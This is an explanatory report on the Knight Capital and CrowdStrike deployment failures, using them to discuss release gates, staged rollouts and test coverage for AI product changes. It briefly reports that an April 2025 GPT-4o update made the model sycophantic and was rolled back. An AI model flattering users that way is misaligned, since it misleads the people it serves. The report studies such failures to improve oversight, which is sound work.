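# Knight Capital 2012 and CrowdStrike 2024: what two deployment failures show about controls on AI model releases

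## What a release gate is, and the two failures in brief

Deployment means moving a software change from the people who wrote it to the systems that customers use. Firms that run large computer services deploy changes constantly, and most check them first. A *release gate* is a check that a change must pass before it reaches users or live systems. It is like the annual roadworthiness test that a car must pass to be allowed on the road.

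On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software installation. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers with a faulty data file. Both firms had controls, but Knight had no required check for the step that went wrong, and CrowdStrike's faulty file passed a check. Developers of *frontier models*, the AI models among the most capable of their time, also send frequent changes to live systems and have to decide which changes to check and how thoroughly.

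### One change, from its author to the live system

Suppose a programmer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. A colleague reads the new code and asks for corrections, a step called code review. A computer then builds the program and runs automated tests, some on the new code alone and others on the whole system. If the tests pass, an authorized person approves the release.

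Any of these steps can be a gate, but only if the change cannot go ahead without it. *Release Engineering*, a chapter on how Google builds and ships its software, describes restrictions on who may approve changes to source code, create a new release, deploy it or change how a program is built. Google's engineers also rerun the tests on the exact version they are about to ship. Late fixes can produce a version that exists nowhere else, and test results from an earlier version are poor evidence about it.

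The next step is installation, which means copying the approved code to the machines that will run it. A careful company uses a *staged rollout*, sending the change to successively larger groups and deciding after each whether to continue or stop. Engineers call the first small group the *canary*. Google varies the pace with the risk. For a large public service, it may start with one cluster of machines and expand exponentially. For sensitive infrastructure, it may spread the rollout over several days and several parts of the world.

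Programmers often install the code for a new feature but leave the feature off, then turn it on later by changing a setting called a feature flag. Installing the code and activating it are then separate changes, and they can happen a long time apart.

An outage at Google's cloud computing business in June 2025 illustrates this difference, because Google had staged the installation of a new feature but not its activation. According to the company's incident report, which Willison (2025) excerpts, Google added the feature on 29 May to the system that checks customers' usage quotas, and installed it region by region. The rollout went smoothly because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. When somebody first made such a change, on 12 June, the program crashed and customers began to see errors. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company's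 judgement that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault before the code reached customers.

Google's fault was a *latent defect*, which is a defect that has no effect until a later change triggers it. A spare tyre that went flat in the boot years ago is one example. Knight also had a latent defect, dating from 2005, and so did CrowdStrike, whose defect had reached customers in February 2024.

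After activation, a person or program monitors the system by comparing error rates and complaints with their normal levels. If the new delivery charges turn out to be wrong, the shop can perform a *rollback*, which returns the live system to its earlier version. Some systems also have an *automatic halt*, a control that, like a household fuse, stops the system when it crosses a preset limit, without waiting for a person.

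Three months after the CrowdStrike failure, CISA, the FBI and the ACSC published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide to the whole release process. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency and the ACSC is its Australian counterpart.) The ACSC (2024) referred to the outage when it introduced the guide. In the guide's sequence, a company plans a change, tests it, has its own staff use it, releases it to a canary group, and then rolls it out more widely in a controlled way. The company then returns to planning with what it has learned. The agencies ask technology leaders to put "all code and configuration changes" through this sequence.

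That "all" is a requirement about *gate coverage*, the share of consequential changes that a gate applies to. An airport that X-rays every passenger's bag but not the caterers' trolleys has a good gate with poor coverage. Coverage tends to depend on *release type*, the category under which a company files a change, such as new software or configuration. A company has a *release-type exemption* when a rule or habit lets one category of change skip checks that another must pass.

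### The two failures

Knight Capital handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. From 27 July 2012, it installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the system that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and an old, defective trading function on that machine came back into use when the market opened. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million getting rid of the unwanted positions. These facts come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

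CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product whose "sensor" runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a new file of detection data. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes the file as a "content configuration update", as distinct from new sensor software. When the sensor read the file, it tried to use memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, which protected computers that connected after that but did not fix those that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines, and said the disruption was so broad because of the kind of enterprise that uses CrowdStrike.

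Two terms from financial auditing help in comparing the failures. A lock on a shop door has *design effectiveness* if it would keep a burglar out when locked, and *operating effectiveness* if someone locks it every night. The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, explains how to test both in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of companies' internal controls over their accounts. An auditor tests the design by determining whether the control would prevent or detect a serious error if competent people operated it as prescribed, and tests the operation by determining whether they do. Asking the staff is not enough evidence; the strongest test is to carry out the control again and compare the results. The PCAOB allows a control to count as effective despite some lapses, but a release gate should meet a stricter standard, because one missed server was enough to cause the failure at Knight.

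According to published accounts, nobody at either firm skipped a deployment check that the firm's own rules required. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation. CrowdStrike's validation program did check the faulty file, but against a wrong assumption about the software that would read it. Both are design weaknesses, and a review limited to whether existing controls work will miss them. Knight had carried out such a review in 2011. The SEC found that staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

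### What can change in an AI product

The phrase "releasing a model" can refer to more than one kind of event, because a product such as ChatGPT or Claude is made of parts, and its developer can change most of them separately.

| Part | What it is | Does changing it retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output | Yes: new weights come from training |
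| Later training | Further training of an existing model, to adjust its manner, helpfulness or safety | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that a developer gives a deployed model | No |
| Default settings | Choices that apply unless the user picks otherwise, such as how long the model reasons before it answers | No |
| Tools | Functions the model can call on, such as web search or running code | No |
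| Safety filters | Separate programs that screen what users send and what the model produces | No |
| Serving software | The programs that route requests to the model and compute its output | No |

A product can keep the same name through any of these changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to GPT-4o, then a mainstay of ChatGPT, in the year after its launch. Each involved new training, but users continued to see the same model name. The fifth, in April 2025, made the model so eager to please that OpenAI withdrew the update. Late on a Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. If a company can change part of a product quickly to fix a fault, it can also introduce a fault by changing that part in a hurry.

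Several documented faults involved no new training. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug in the code for clearing the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. All three changes were in the product around the model, so customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface noticed nothing.

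Serving software can also alter a model's answers. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025: one in request routing, one in server configuration, and one in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the server fault corrupted the text that some users received. More often, the effect is an outage. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) records that a network misconfiguration in December 2025 cut off requests to several Claude models for over an hour.

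The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that no single failure does too much harm. Loosening a safety filter weakens one of these safeguards without changing the model or any test results for it.

Release does not happen at a single moment, either. *Internal deployment*, the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, may begin well before the public gets access, or continue without the public ever getting it. A gate at the public launch of new weights therefore covers one type of release at one point. OpenAI similarly concluded from its April 2025 update, which it had expected to be subtle and had not announced in advance, that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

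### Where the evidence comes from

The account of Knight rests mainly on the SEC's order of 16 October 2013, which settled the case. Knight accepted the SEC's jurisdiction but consented to the order "without admitting or denying the findings", which were never tested at trial. The firm agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risks of that access. Because the legal question was whether Knight's controls met the rule, the order describes in unusual detail which controls the firm had, which it lacked and what its own reviews had overlooked.

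The main sources on the CrowdStrike failure are two reports by the company. It published a preliminary review on 24 July 2024, five days after the crash, and the fuller *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) on 6 August. CrowdStrike is more candid about testing in the second report, which contains six findings, each with the remedy the company had made or planned. Both reports use what CrowdStrike calls "generalized terminology" for its systems, so they outline the release process but don't give the internal procedures. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to examine the sensor's code, and their work had only begun when the second report came out. The estimate of 8.5 million machines is Microsoft's.

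Accounts of faults in AI products also come largely from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish about their own mistakes, and like CrowdStrike, they had customers to reassure.

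## How Knight Capital's old trading code was switched on

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's trading system and routed them to exchanges. Because one exchange may have too few shares on offer to fill a whole order, SMARS could split an incoming "parent" order into several smaller "child" orders and send those to different exchanges. It had to keep count of the shares across the child orders. SMARS worked at high speed without human involvement and, according to the SEC, accounted for about one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

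The fault behind the 2012 loss was in the counting, and Knight had introduced it seven years earlier.

### From 2003 to 2012

SMARS once had a trading function called Power Peg. As Power Peg sent child orders, other code counted the shares bought or sold and stopped Power Peg when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it.

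In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps so that it could use the code in another application. The move disabled the count inside Power Peg, which meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg, so nobody discovered this latent defect. It did no harm for seven years because no order used Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code in 2012 for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to give small investors better prices. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July, about four weeks before it opened. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg entirely, but the programmers reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes/no setting that came with each order, unlike the feature flags that a company sets once for a whole system. "Yes" marked an order for the new programme on servers with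 the new code, but still meant Power Peg on servers with the old code.

Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and deploying code, but the firm had none for SMARS, which could send orders straight to the exchanges.

Even a careful reader of the new code would probably have missed the danger, because the code itself could be correct, as it was on seven servers. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that the failure involved two features and spanned seven years, so an engineer had to examine the code and servers that the new programme inherited.

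### One order for 1,000 shares

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and SMARS buys them through child orders of 100 shares each. One hundred shares is close to the average size of Knight's trades that morning.

| Child orders filled | Shares bought | A server with the new code | The eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | Sends another child order | Sends another child order |
| 10 | 1,000 | Stops: the order is complete | Sends another child order |
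| 11 | 1,100 | | Sends another child order |
| 100 | 10,000 | | Sends another child order |

The two servers behave identically until the tenth child order is filled. The updated server then compares the 1,000 shares bought with the 1,000 ordered and stops. Power Peg doesn't keep a total, so it continues to send child orders as if none had been filled. Knight is left owning every share bought beyond the customer's 1,000.

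Another part of Knight's order-handling system recorded that the parent orders were complete. That information would have stopped the trading, but nothing passed it back to SMARS, the router.

This account took more than a year to become public. Knight first blamed trading software installed "that day", in a filing of 9 August 2012 quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Later that month, IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu* relayed a Bloomberg story in which two unnamed sources said a dormant system had been reactivated and had multiplied trades by a thousand. The sources were right about the dormant system, but the SEC found no multiplier. A multiplier would have produced a fixed excess for each order, whereas Power Peg's excess grew for as long as the server stayed connected to the market.

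### The scale of the trading and the loss

The defective code processed 212 parent orders, all of them small and from retail investors. In 45 minutes, it turned them into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. That is an average of about 19,000 executions and nearly 1.9 million shares per parent order, at a rate of roughly 1,500 trades a second.

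These averages cover more than the one missed server. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made Power Peg run there too. The SEC does not break down the 212 orders by server.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Its trading had also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than ten percent. A firm that pushes a price up by buying can expect to get less than it paid when it sells, and a firm that pushes a price down by selling short can expect to pay more than it received when it buys the shares back. Knight's eventual loss was about 7% of the two positions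 combined.

Published figures for that loss differ slightly. Knight first estimated it at $440 million. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012, gives a trading loss of $457.6 million before tax. The company's third-quarter results had given $461.1 million, which included related costs, among them $3.5 million in professional fees. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" is consistent with that larger total. Knight had earned $187.1 million before tax in 2011, so the loss equaled almost two and a half years of pre-tax profit at that rate.

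Popper (2012) opened the *New York Times* report on the day after the failure with "$10 million a minute." That is about the average loss over 45 minutes, whether calculated from the first estimate of $440 million ($9.8 million a minute) or the final one of $460 million ($10.2 million). Knight acquired the positions in those 45 minutes, but the size of the loss depended on the prices it got when it later traded out of them.

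On 6 August, Knight raised $400 million by selling preferred shares that buyers could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. The ordinary shares had closed above $11.50 throughout the previous quarter. Less than a year later, in July 2013, Knight's parent company combined with a rival, GETCO.

### Would one different decision have prevented it?

The SEC found that a technician did not copy the new code to one of Knight's eight servers, but it gave no reason. People often say that the technician forgot the server, which goes further than the SEC's finding. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes the installation as manual but also says that "the deployment script failed silently". The SEC's order mentions no script. If there was one, the technician may have had good reason to think that all eight servers were up to date, and "forgot" would be unfair.

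John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about learning from accidents, thinks the order cannot settle such questions. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), he argues that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and that a list of things people failed to do cannot explain what they did. He would want to know, for example, why the technician was confident that the job was finished and why programmers moved the counting code in 2005. The SEC did not answer the first question. It partly answered the second by explaining that Knight wanted the counting code for another application, in a passage that Allspaw left out of his annotated copy.

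His objection is strongest against explanations of the technician's behaviour. But a control should work whatever the technician believed, so when choosing one it is reasonable to change one link in the chain at a time and ask whether Knight would still have lost the money.

The SEC thought that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled count. It also thought that a procedure for handling the warning e-mails sent before the market opened could have averted the loss. The SEC wrote "could" each time, and someone at Knight would still have had to act on what was found.

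Engineers have proposed other changes. Doug Seven's blog post *Knightmare* (2014), one of the best-known retellings, argues that an automated installation would have avoided the error. Several of his readers disagreed and blamed the reused flag or the dead code. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) makes a related proposal using Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone networks. In Erlang, a programmer would add a new kind of message instead of reusing a flag. An outdated server would crash when it received a message it could not handle, and a supervising program would restart it while the updated servers kept running.

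| Single change | Who suggested it | Likely result on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Power Peg when Knight stopped using it in 2003 | Follows from the SEC's facts; some readers of *Knightmare* also blamed the dead code | No loss of this kind, even with a missed server |
| Retest Power Peg after moving the counting code in 2005 | SEC | No runaway trading, if Knight then repaired or deleted Power Peg |
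| Give the new programme its own flag | Readers of *Knightmare*; *Miscomputation in software* has a similar idea | Trouble with new orders on one server, but no Power Peg |
| Have a second technician check the installation | SEC | No loss, if the check covered all eight servers |
| Automate the installation | *Knightmare* | No loss, if the program's list of servers was complete |
| Test the new code more thoroughly | Follows from the SEC's facts | The same loss, because the new code worked |

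The popular summary is right that Knight would not have lost the money if the technician had copied the code to the eighth server. But Knight would also have avoided the loss if it had deleted Power Peg or created a new flag. Those decisions belonged to other people, and one of them dated back nine years. The SEC also attributed the failure to more than the technician's mistake. When it announced the case, it named two "critical technology missteps", the 2005 code move and the 2012 installation.

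Richard Cook, a co-author of *Behind Human Error*, wrote in a comment on Allspaw's post that investigators pick out the causes they think somebody can change, which is why air accident reports never list gravity. A regulator that enforces rules about procedures will tend to find missing procedures, and a speaker on automated deployment will tend to find too little automation. The table has the same bias, since every row is something that a software firm could have done. It can't show which cause was the "real" one, but readers can use it to compare the changes by how much each depends on people getting things right.

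As an illustration, if a technician copies code correctly to each server 999 times out of 1,000, about one release in 125 will miss at least one of eight servers. Over 100 releases, the chance of at least one miss is about 55%. A second technician who independently catches nine misses out of ten would reduce that to about 8%. That large improvement takes very little work, which supports the SEC's choice of a second technician's review as its example. But 8% is still too high for a mistake that can cost $460 million.

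A new flag would have made the missed server much less dangerous. The old code on that server would have received no instruction to start Power Peg, so the worst likely outcome was that one server in eight would reject or mishandle the new orders. Reusing the flag seems the hardest to defend of Knight's decisions in 2012, because it gave one instruction two meanings and relied on a perfect installation to keep them apart. Knight could also have avoided it with little effort, although a new flag might have required changes in the systems that passed orders to SMARS.

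It is harder to judge whether automated deployment would have prevented the failure. A reader of *Knightmare* with nearly 20 years in the field, more than half of them in finance, thought it "might" have helped. Someone has to give an automated installer a list of servers and a description of what should be on them. If the eighth server was missing from the technician's list, it could have been missing from the installer's too. Another reader suggested removing Power Peg first, verifying that it was gone, and then releasing the new feature. That order is safer because of the verification. Without it, the same missed server would have kept Power Peg through both steps.

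### Checking every server against the approved version

For a model release, the equivalent of the check Knight lacked is to compare what each server is running with what the company approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "deployment verification across every node" (a node is a single machine) and lists it among four controls drawn from the Knight case. The others are dead code removal, disciplined alert handling, and automated rollback. Rollback would have helped Knight only if the earlier version had been safe to return to.

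A simple comparison can show whether each server has the approved release. A program can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the contents of any file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A company can record the hashes of the release it has approved, compute them again on each server, and keep customers' requests away from any server whose hashes don't match. Knight could have done this for its eight servers in a few minutes.

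Knight's experience suggests that a check of deployed versions should take its list of servers from the system that distributes requests, since any machine that receives requests can do harm, even if it isn't on the installer's list. The check also has to confirm that each server is running the version currently approved for it. Knight's eighth server was running code that the firm had used for years, so a check that accepted any known version would have passed it. In a staged rollout, servers run different versions on purpose, so the check needs a record of which version each server should have.

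The approved version of an AI product has to include its system prompt and safety filters as well as its weights. If one server has the right weights but an outdated prompt or filter, some customers will get answers that the company never meant to release. The company may be slow to find the cause from complaints, because most requests go to other servers and get normal answers. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault similarly affected only some of the customers who asked for the same model.

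Testing the live product from outside is a weak substitute for checking the servers. If one server in eight is faulty and requests are sent to servers at random, ten test requests will all miss it about 26% of the time. If one server in 1,000 is faulty, 100 test requests will all miss it about 90% of the time. Even a request that reaches the faulty server may not trigger the fault, and at Knight only flagged orders did.

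Matching fingerprints confirm that a server has the approved release, but not that the release is safe. CrowdStrike's customers received the file the company had checked, so a version check would have passed on every machine that crashed.

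## How a faulty CrowdStrike file passed its tests

Channel File 291, the file that crashed millions of Windows computers, had tested as "clean or good" before its release on 19 July 2024. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said so under oath that September, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). When a congressman asked whether somebody had gone outside the company's process, Meyers said staff had followed it. The file triggered a latent defect in sensor software that had also passed its tests and that customers had been running for months.

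### The sensor, its forms and its rules

In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave its Falcon sensor the ability to examine named pipes, which are channels that programs on the same computer use to pass data to each other. Ordinary Windows software uses named pipes all the time, and so do the tools attackers use to control machines they have broken into. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, the July file was meant to catch some newly observed malicious uses.

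CrowdStrike had divided this ability between code and data. The code, called a *Template Type*, is like a blank form with a fixed set of fields. CrowdStrike builds it into the sensor, so it changes only when customers install a new sensor version. The data, called a *Template Instance*, is like a completed form, with a pattern in each field for the sensor to look for. Engineers can write new instances whenever they learn of a new kind of attack. They bundle the instances into numbered channel files and send them out separately from new sensor versions, by a faster route.

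Two programs then read a channel file. The *Content Validator* runs on CrowdStrike's systems and checks the file before release. The *Content Interpreter* is part of the sensor on the customer's computer. When a program creates a named pipe, the sensor collects facts, called inputs, about the event, and the interpreter compares them with the patterns in the instance.

A simplified form might have three fields: the pipe's name, the program that created it and the user's account. An engineer who cares only about the name would write a pattern in the first field and put a *wildcard*, a pattern that matches anything, in the other two. The real form for named pipes had 21 fields.

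### Twenty inputs for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis attributes the crash to a mismatch between the file that defined the new Template Type, which listed 21 inputs, and the sensor code, which supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm while field 21 held a wildcard, because the interpreter did not have to read the 21st input. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new instances for named pipes, one of which was the first to contain a specific pattern in field 21.

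| Field 21 contains | What the interpreter does | If the sensor supplies 21 inputs | If the sensor supplies 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wildcard | Skips the comparison, since anything matches | Works | Works |
| A specific pattern | Fetches the 21st input and compares it with the pattern | Works | Reads past the end of the list, and Windows crashes |

The sensor held its inputs as a list of 20 memory addresses, each of which led to a piece of text. To find the 21st, the interpreter read the position just after the end of the list and treated the number there as an address. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. They normally prevent it with a bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list, but the interpreter had none. It had a weaker check for an address of zero, the usual sign of a missing value. In the crash report that CrowdStrike published,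 the number was not zero, so it passed this check, but it did not lead to any valid memory.

When an out-of-bounds read crashes an ordinary application, the rest of the system keeps running. But CrowdStrike's interpreter ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). Microsoft studied its customers' crash reports and confirmed the out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver. It did not determine how the file had caused the read, so the explanation for that comes from CrowdStrike's analysis.

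CrowdStrike's shorter accounts of the miscount could mislead readers into thinking that the July file had more fields than earlier ones. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says the sensor expected 20 input fields "while the update provided 21", and Meyers told Congress in his prepared statement that the July configuration contained an extra input. According to the full analysis, the count had been wrong since February, and the only new thing in July was a specific pattern in a field that had been there all along. A tester who compared the number of fields in the July file and earlier files would have found nothing unusual.

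### Why each check passed

CrowdStrike could first have caught the miscount when it built the sensor. The build tools had both numbers, 21 in the definition and 20 in the code, but did not compare them.

Engineers then tested the new Template Type by hand and also ran a fixed set of 12 automated test cases on every supported version of Windows. They checked whether the right data reached the Template Type and whether the right alerts came out. They chose the test data manually and used a wildcard in field 21 of every test instance, so the tests never varied that field. They did vary the version of Windows, but that made no difference to this fault. CrowdStrike ran these tests during development and again on release builds, with the same result each time.

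On 5 March 2024, CrowdStrike ran a stress test across a variety of operating systems and workloads, measuring the load on the computer, the effect on performance and the number of detections. For such tests, CrowdStrike uses an instance that matches any possible value in the fields. This is a sensible way to create a heavy load, since every event then counts as a match. But such an instance can match without reading the 21st input, so the test could not have revealed this fault.

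The last check was the Content Validator, which examined the July file itself. It compared the file with the definition, which listed 21 inputs, so it treated a pattern in field 21 as valid. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator, but the comparison seems to have been correct. The number of inputs in the definition was wrong. The engineers who wrote the July instance relied on the same number, because the on-screen form they used was generated from the same definition.

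CrowdStrike did not run the July file in a sensor on a Windows computer before releasing it. It had tested the Template Type and its first instance this way, but relied on the validator for later instances. The airline Delta (2024) alleged in its legal complaint against CrowdStrike that a test on "even one computer" would have crashed that computer. CrowdStrike's own description of the fault supports this allegation. The crash came at the next named-pipe event after the file arrived, and such events are part of normal Windows activity, so a test machine with the affected sensor would very probably have crashed soon after loading the file.

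The Stack, a technology news site, reported complaints that the root cause analysis did not explain the organisational reasons why nobody ran that test. John Allspaw had made a similar complaint about the SEC's order on Knight. CrowdStrike's preliminary review partly explains the omission. The company released the July instances because of the stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier instances.

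### What the earlier successes could show

CrowdStrike had released four instances for named pipes before July. The first came out on 5 March, straight after the stress test, and the other three between 8 and 24 April. All four had a wildcard in field 21 and worked as expected on customers' computers.

Those successes were evidence that CrowdStrike could deliver the file and that the sensor could read it, but not that field 21 worked. An instance with a wildcard in that field would work whether the sensor supplied the right number of inputs or too few. The four successes were therefore equally likely with the fault and without it, which means they had a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who put the chance of a fault in field 21 at 5% before the first release should still have put it at 5% on 18 July. Another thousand successes of the same kind would not have changed that figure, but one instance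 with a specific pattern in field 21 would have shown whether the fault was there.

CrowdStrike also had a much longer record to reassure it. Meyers testified that the validator had been in use for more than a decade, that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day, and that to his knowledge this problem had never appeared. Ten updates a day for ten years comes to about 36,500. If *n* trials produce no failures, the statistical rule of three gives about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which is about one in 12,000 for 36,500 updates.

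At ten updates a day, a failure rate of one in 12,000 would still mean a failure about every three years. The rule also assumes that the next trial is of the same kind as the earlier ones. The July file did something that no earlier file for named pipes had done, so the long record provided little evidence about whether it would fail.

### Checks that share an assumption

Meyers called the failure "a perfect storm of issues", and the root cause analysis describes a "confluence". Both phrases suggest that several separate safeguards happened to fail on the same day. If four independent checks each miss one fault in ten, all four will miss only one fault in 10,000.

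CrowdStrike's checks were not independent. The automated tests, the stress test and the four early releases all used a wildcard in field 21. The validator and the engineers' form both expected 21 fields because they relied on the same definition. Once the first test had missed the fault, the later ones were almost certain to miss it too, so the number of checks overstated the protection.

A check cannot expose a false assumption in a change if the check relies on the same assumption. It has to get the relevant fact from another source. In this case, the actual number of inputs was in the sensor code. CrowdStrike could have found it by comparing that code with the definition or by running the new file in the sensor.

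The same is true of a test suite that approves an AI model. Suppose a developer gives a new model 1,000 test questions, each in a fresh conversation and without tools, and the model answers all of them acceptably. The result is evidence about how the model handles single questions, but very little evidence about how it handles the fiftieth message of a long conversation, or how it behaves when it can search the web and run code. Like field 21 before July, those conditions are present in the product but were never exercised in the tests.

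Shared assumptions can enter such a suite in several ways. If one team writes both the safety training and the safety tests from one list of dangerous requests, any danger missing from the list will be missing from both. If the testers use an old system prompt, they are testing a different product from the one customers will use. If a second model grades the answers, it may make the same mistakes as the first and mark wrong answers as right.

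A developer can reduce the problem by recording the conditions under which the model passed each test, including the languages, conversation lengths, tools and system prompt, and comparing them with the conditions in which customers will use the model. Any condition found only in customer use is untested. It would also help to have some tests written by people who did not help train the model and have not seen the list that guided its training.

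Models are harder to test than CrowdStrike's form. The form had 21 fields, and engineers could test each in turn with a specific pattern. A model accepts almost any text, so nobody can list all the conditions to test. The July fault also appeared every time the interpreter tried to read the missing input, while a model may give a dangerous answer to the same question only occasionally. By the rule of three, 1,000 answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At a million conversations a day, that could mean 3,000 failures a day, and the estimate holds only if those conversations resemble the tests.

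### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike began fixing its checks on the day of the crash. The table lists the changes to validation and testing that the company described on 6 August 2024. CrowdStrike also introduced a staged rollout for content.

| Weakness | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The build tools did not compare the number of inputs in the code with the number in the definition | The tools now check the number | Written 19 July, in use from 27 July |
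| The interpreter had no bounds check | CrowdStrike added one, and a second check that the number of inputs matches what the file requires | Added 25 July, due to reach all affected sensor versions by 9 August |
| The sensor supplied 20 inputs | It now supplies 21 | Due by 9 August |
| The validator allowed a specific pattern in field 21 | It now allows only a wildcard there | Done by 6 August |
| The validator did not know how many inputs the sensor really supplied | It will reject files that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
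| The tests had a wildcard in field 21 | Automated tests now use a specific pattern in each field of every Template Type | Done by 6 August |
| CrowdStrike tested only the first instance of each type | It now tests every new instance before release | Done by 6 August |

The new build check also found no other Template Type with the wrong number of inputs. The ban on specific patterns in field 21 protects customers whose older sensors still supply only 20 inputs.

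The bounds check seems the most valuable of these repairs, because it works even if someone miscounts the inputs. With it, the interpreter could have avoided reading the missing input, and the miscount would probably have disabled only one detection rule. *Software is infrastructure* lists the missing check among CrowdStrike's "malpractices", along with weak validation and inadequate testing. CrowdStrike has also put the Template Type for named pipes through fuzz testing, in which a program feeds software large amounts of random or malformed data. Fuzz testing helps catch errors that shared assumptions hide, because the inputs don't depend on an engineer's idea of what is normal.

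In written answers after the September hearing, CrowdStrike said that the bounds-check repairs were in place. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported that the company now applied the testing principles for its core software to every content release. It had also opened the Falcon Super Lab to test thousands of combinations of operating systems, hardware and other companies' applications. The lab should catch faults that appear only on certain machines, but the July fault was of a different kind, since the original 12 test cases had already run on every supported version of Windows. CrowdStrike's rule that it tests every new instance is more relevant to that fault. All the evidence for the rule comes from CrowdStrike and concerns the rule's design. To judge whether the rule works in practice, an outsider would need the test records for a sample of releases.

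### Whether the file was code

CrowdStrike has maintained since July 2024 that the file was "configuration data" and "not code or a kernel driver". The file's name can confuse readers because it ends in ".sys", as Windows driver names do. Insinuator's *CrowdStrike what is the worldwide BSOD all about* (2024), an outside technical account, broadly agrees with CrowdStrike and describes the content as data that drives the execution of the sensor's detection engine.

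SecurityWeek quotes the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 as claiming that the engine is "Turing-complete", meaning that it could in principle carry out any computation, and that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) replied that the interpreter performs a fixed sequence of text-matching steps and cannot create instructions, reserve new memory or do general arithmetic. CrowdStrike added that two outside security firms had examined the claims.

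Whether a channel file can carry arbitrary instructions matters a great deal for security, because an attacker who tampered with such a file might take over the computer. It matters much less for reliability, because faulty data can also make existing code fail. The pattern in field 21 made the sensor try to read memory that it had never tried to read before, and the computer crashed just as it would have if the fault had been in newly shipped code.

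CrowdStrike's classification affected which checks the file had to pass. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor to WHQL, Microsoft's certification programme for drivers, but not each channel file. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike was required to submit kernel-level "programming and data". The certification tests use whatever channel files are current at the time, but the tests of the February sensor could not have included a released instance for named pipes, because CrowdStrike made the sensor generally available six days before it released the first one.

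The Template Type was clearly code, and it went through CrowdStrike's full process with the wrong number of inputs, so calling the July file code would not have been enough by itself. The full process would still have helped in July because it includes running new software on the company's own computers before customers get it.

Meyers told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike was "now treating the content updates as code", which he did not believe was standard in the industry. In the same answer he repeated that the updates were not code. The two statements are compatible, because a company can decide how thoroughly to test a change by the damage it could do, whether or not the change is code.

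## Kinds of change that skip the full release process

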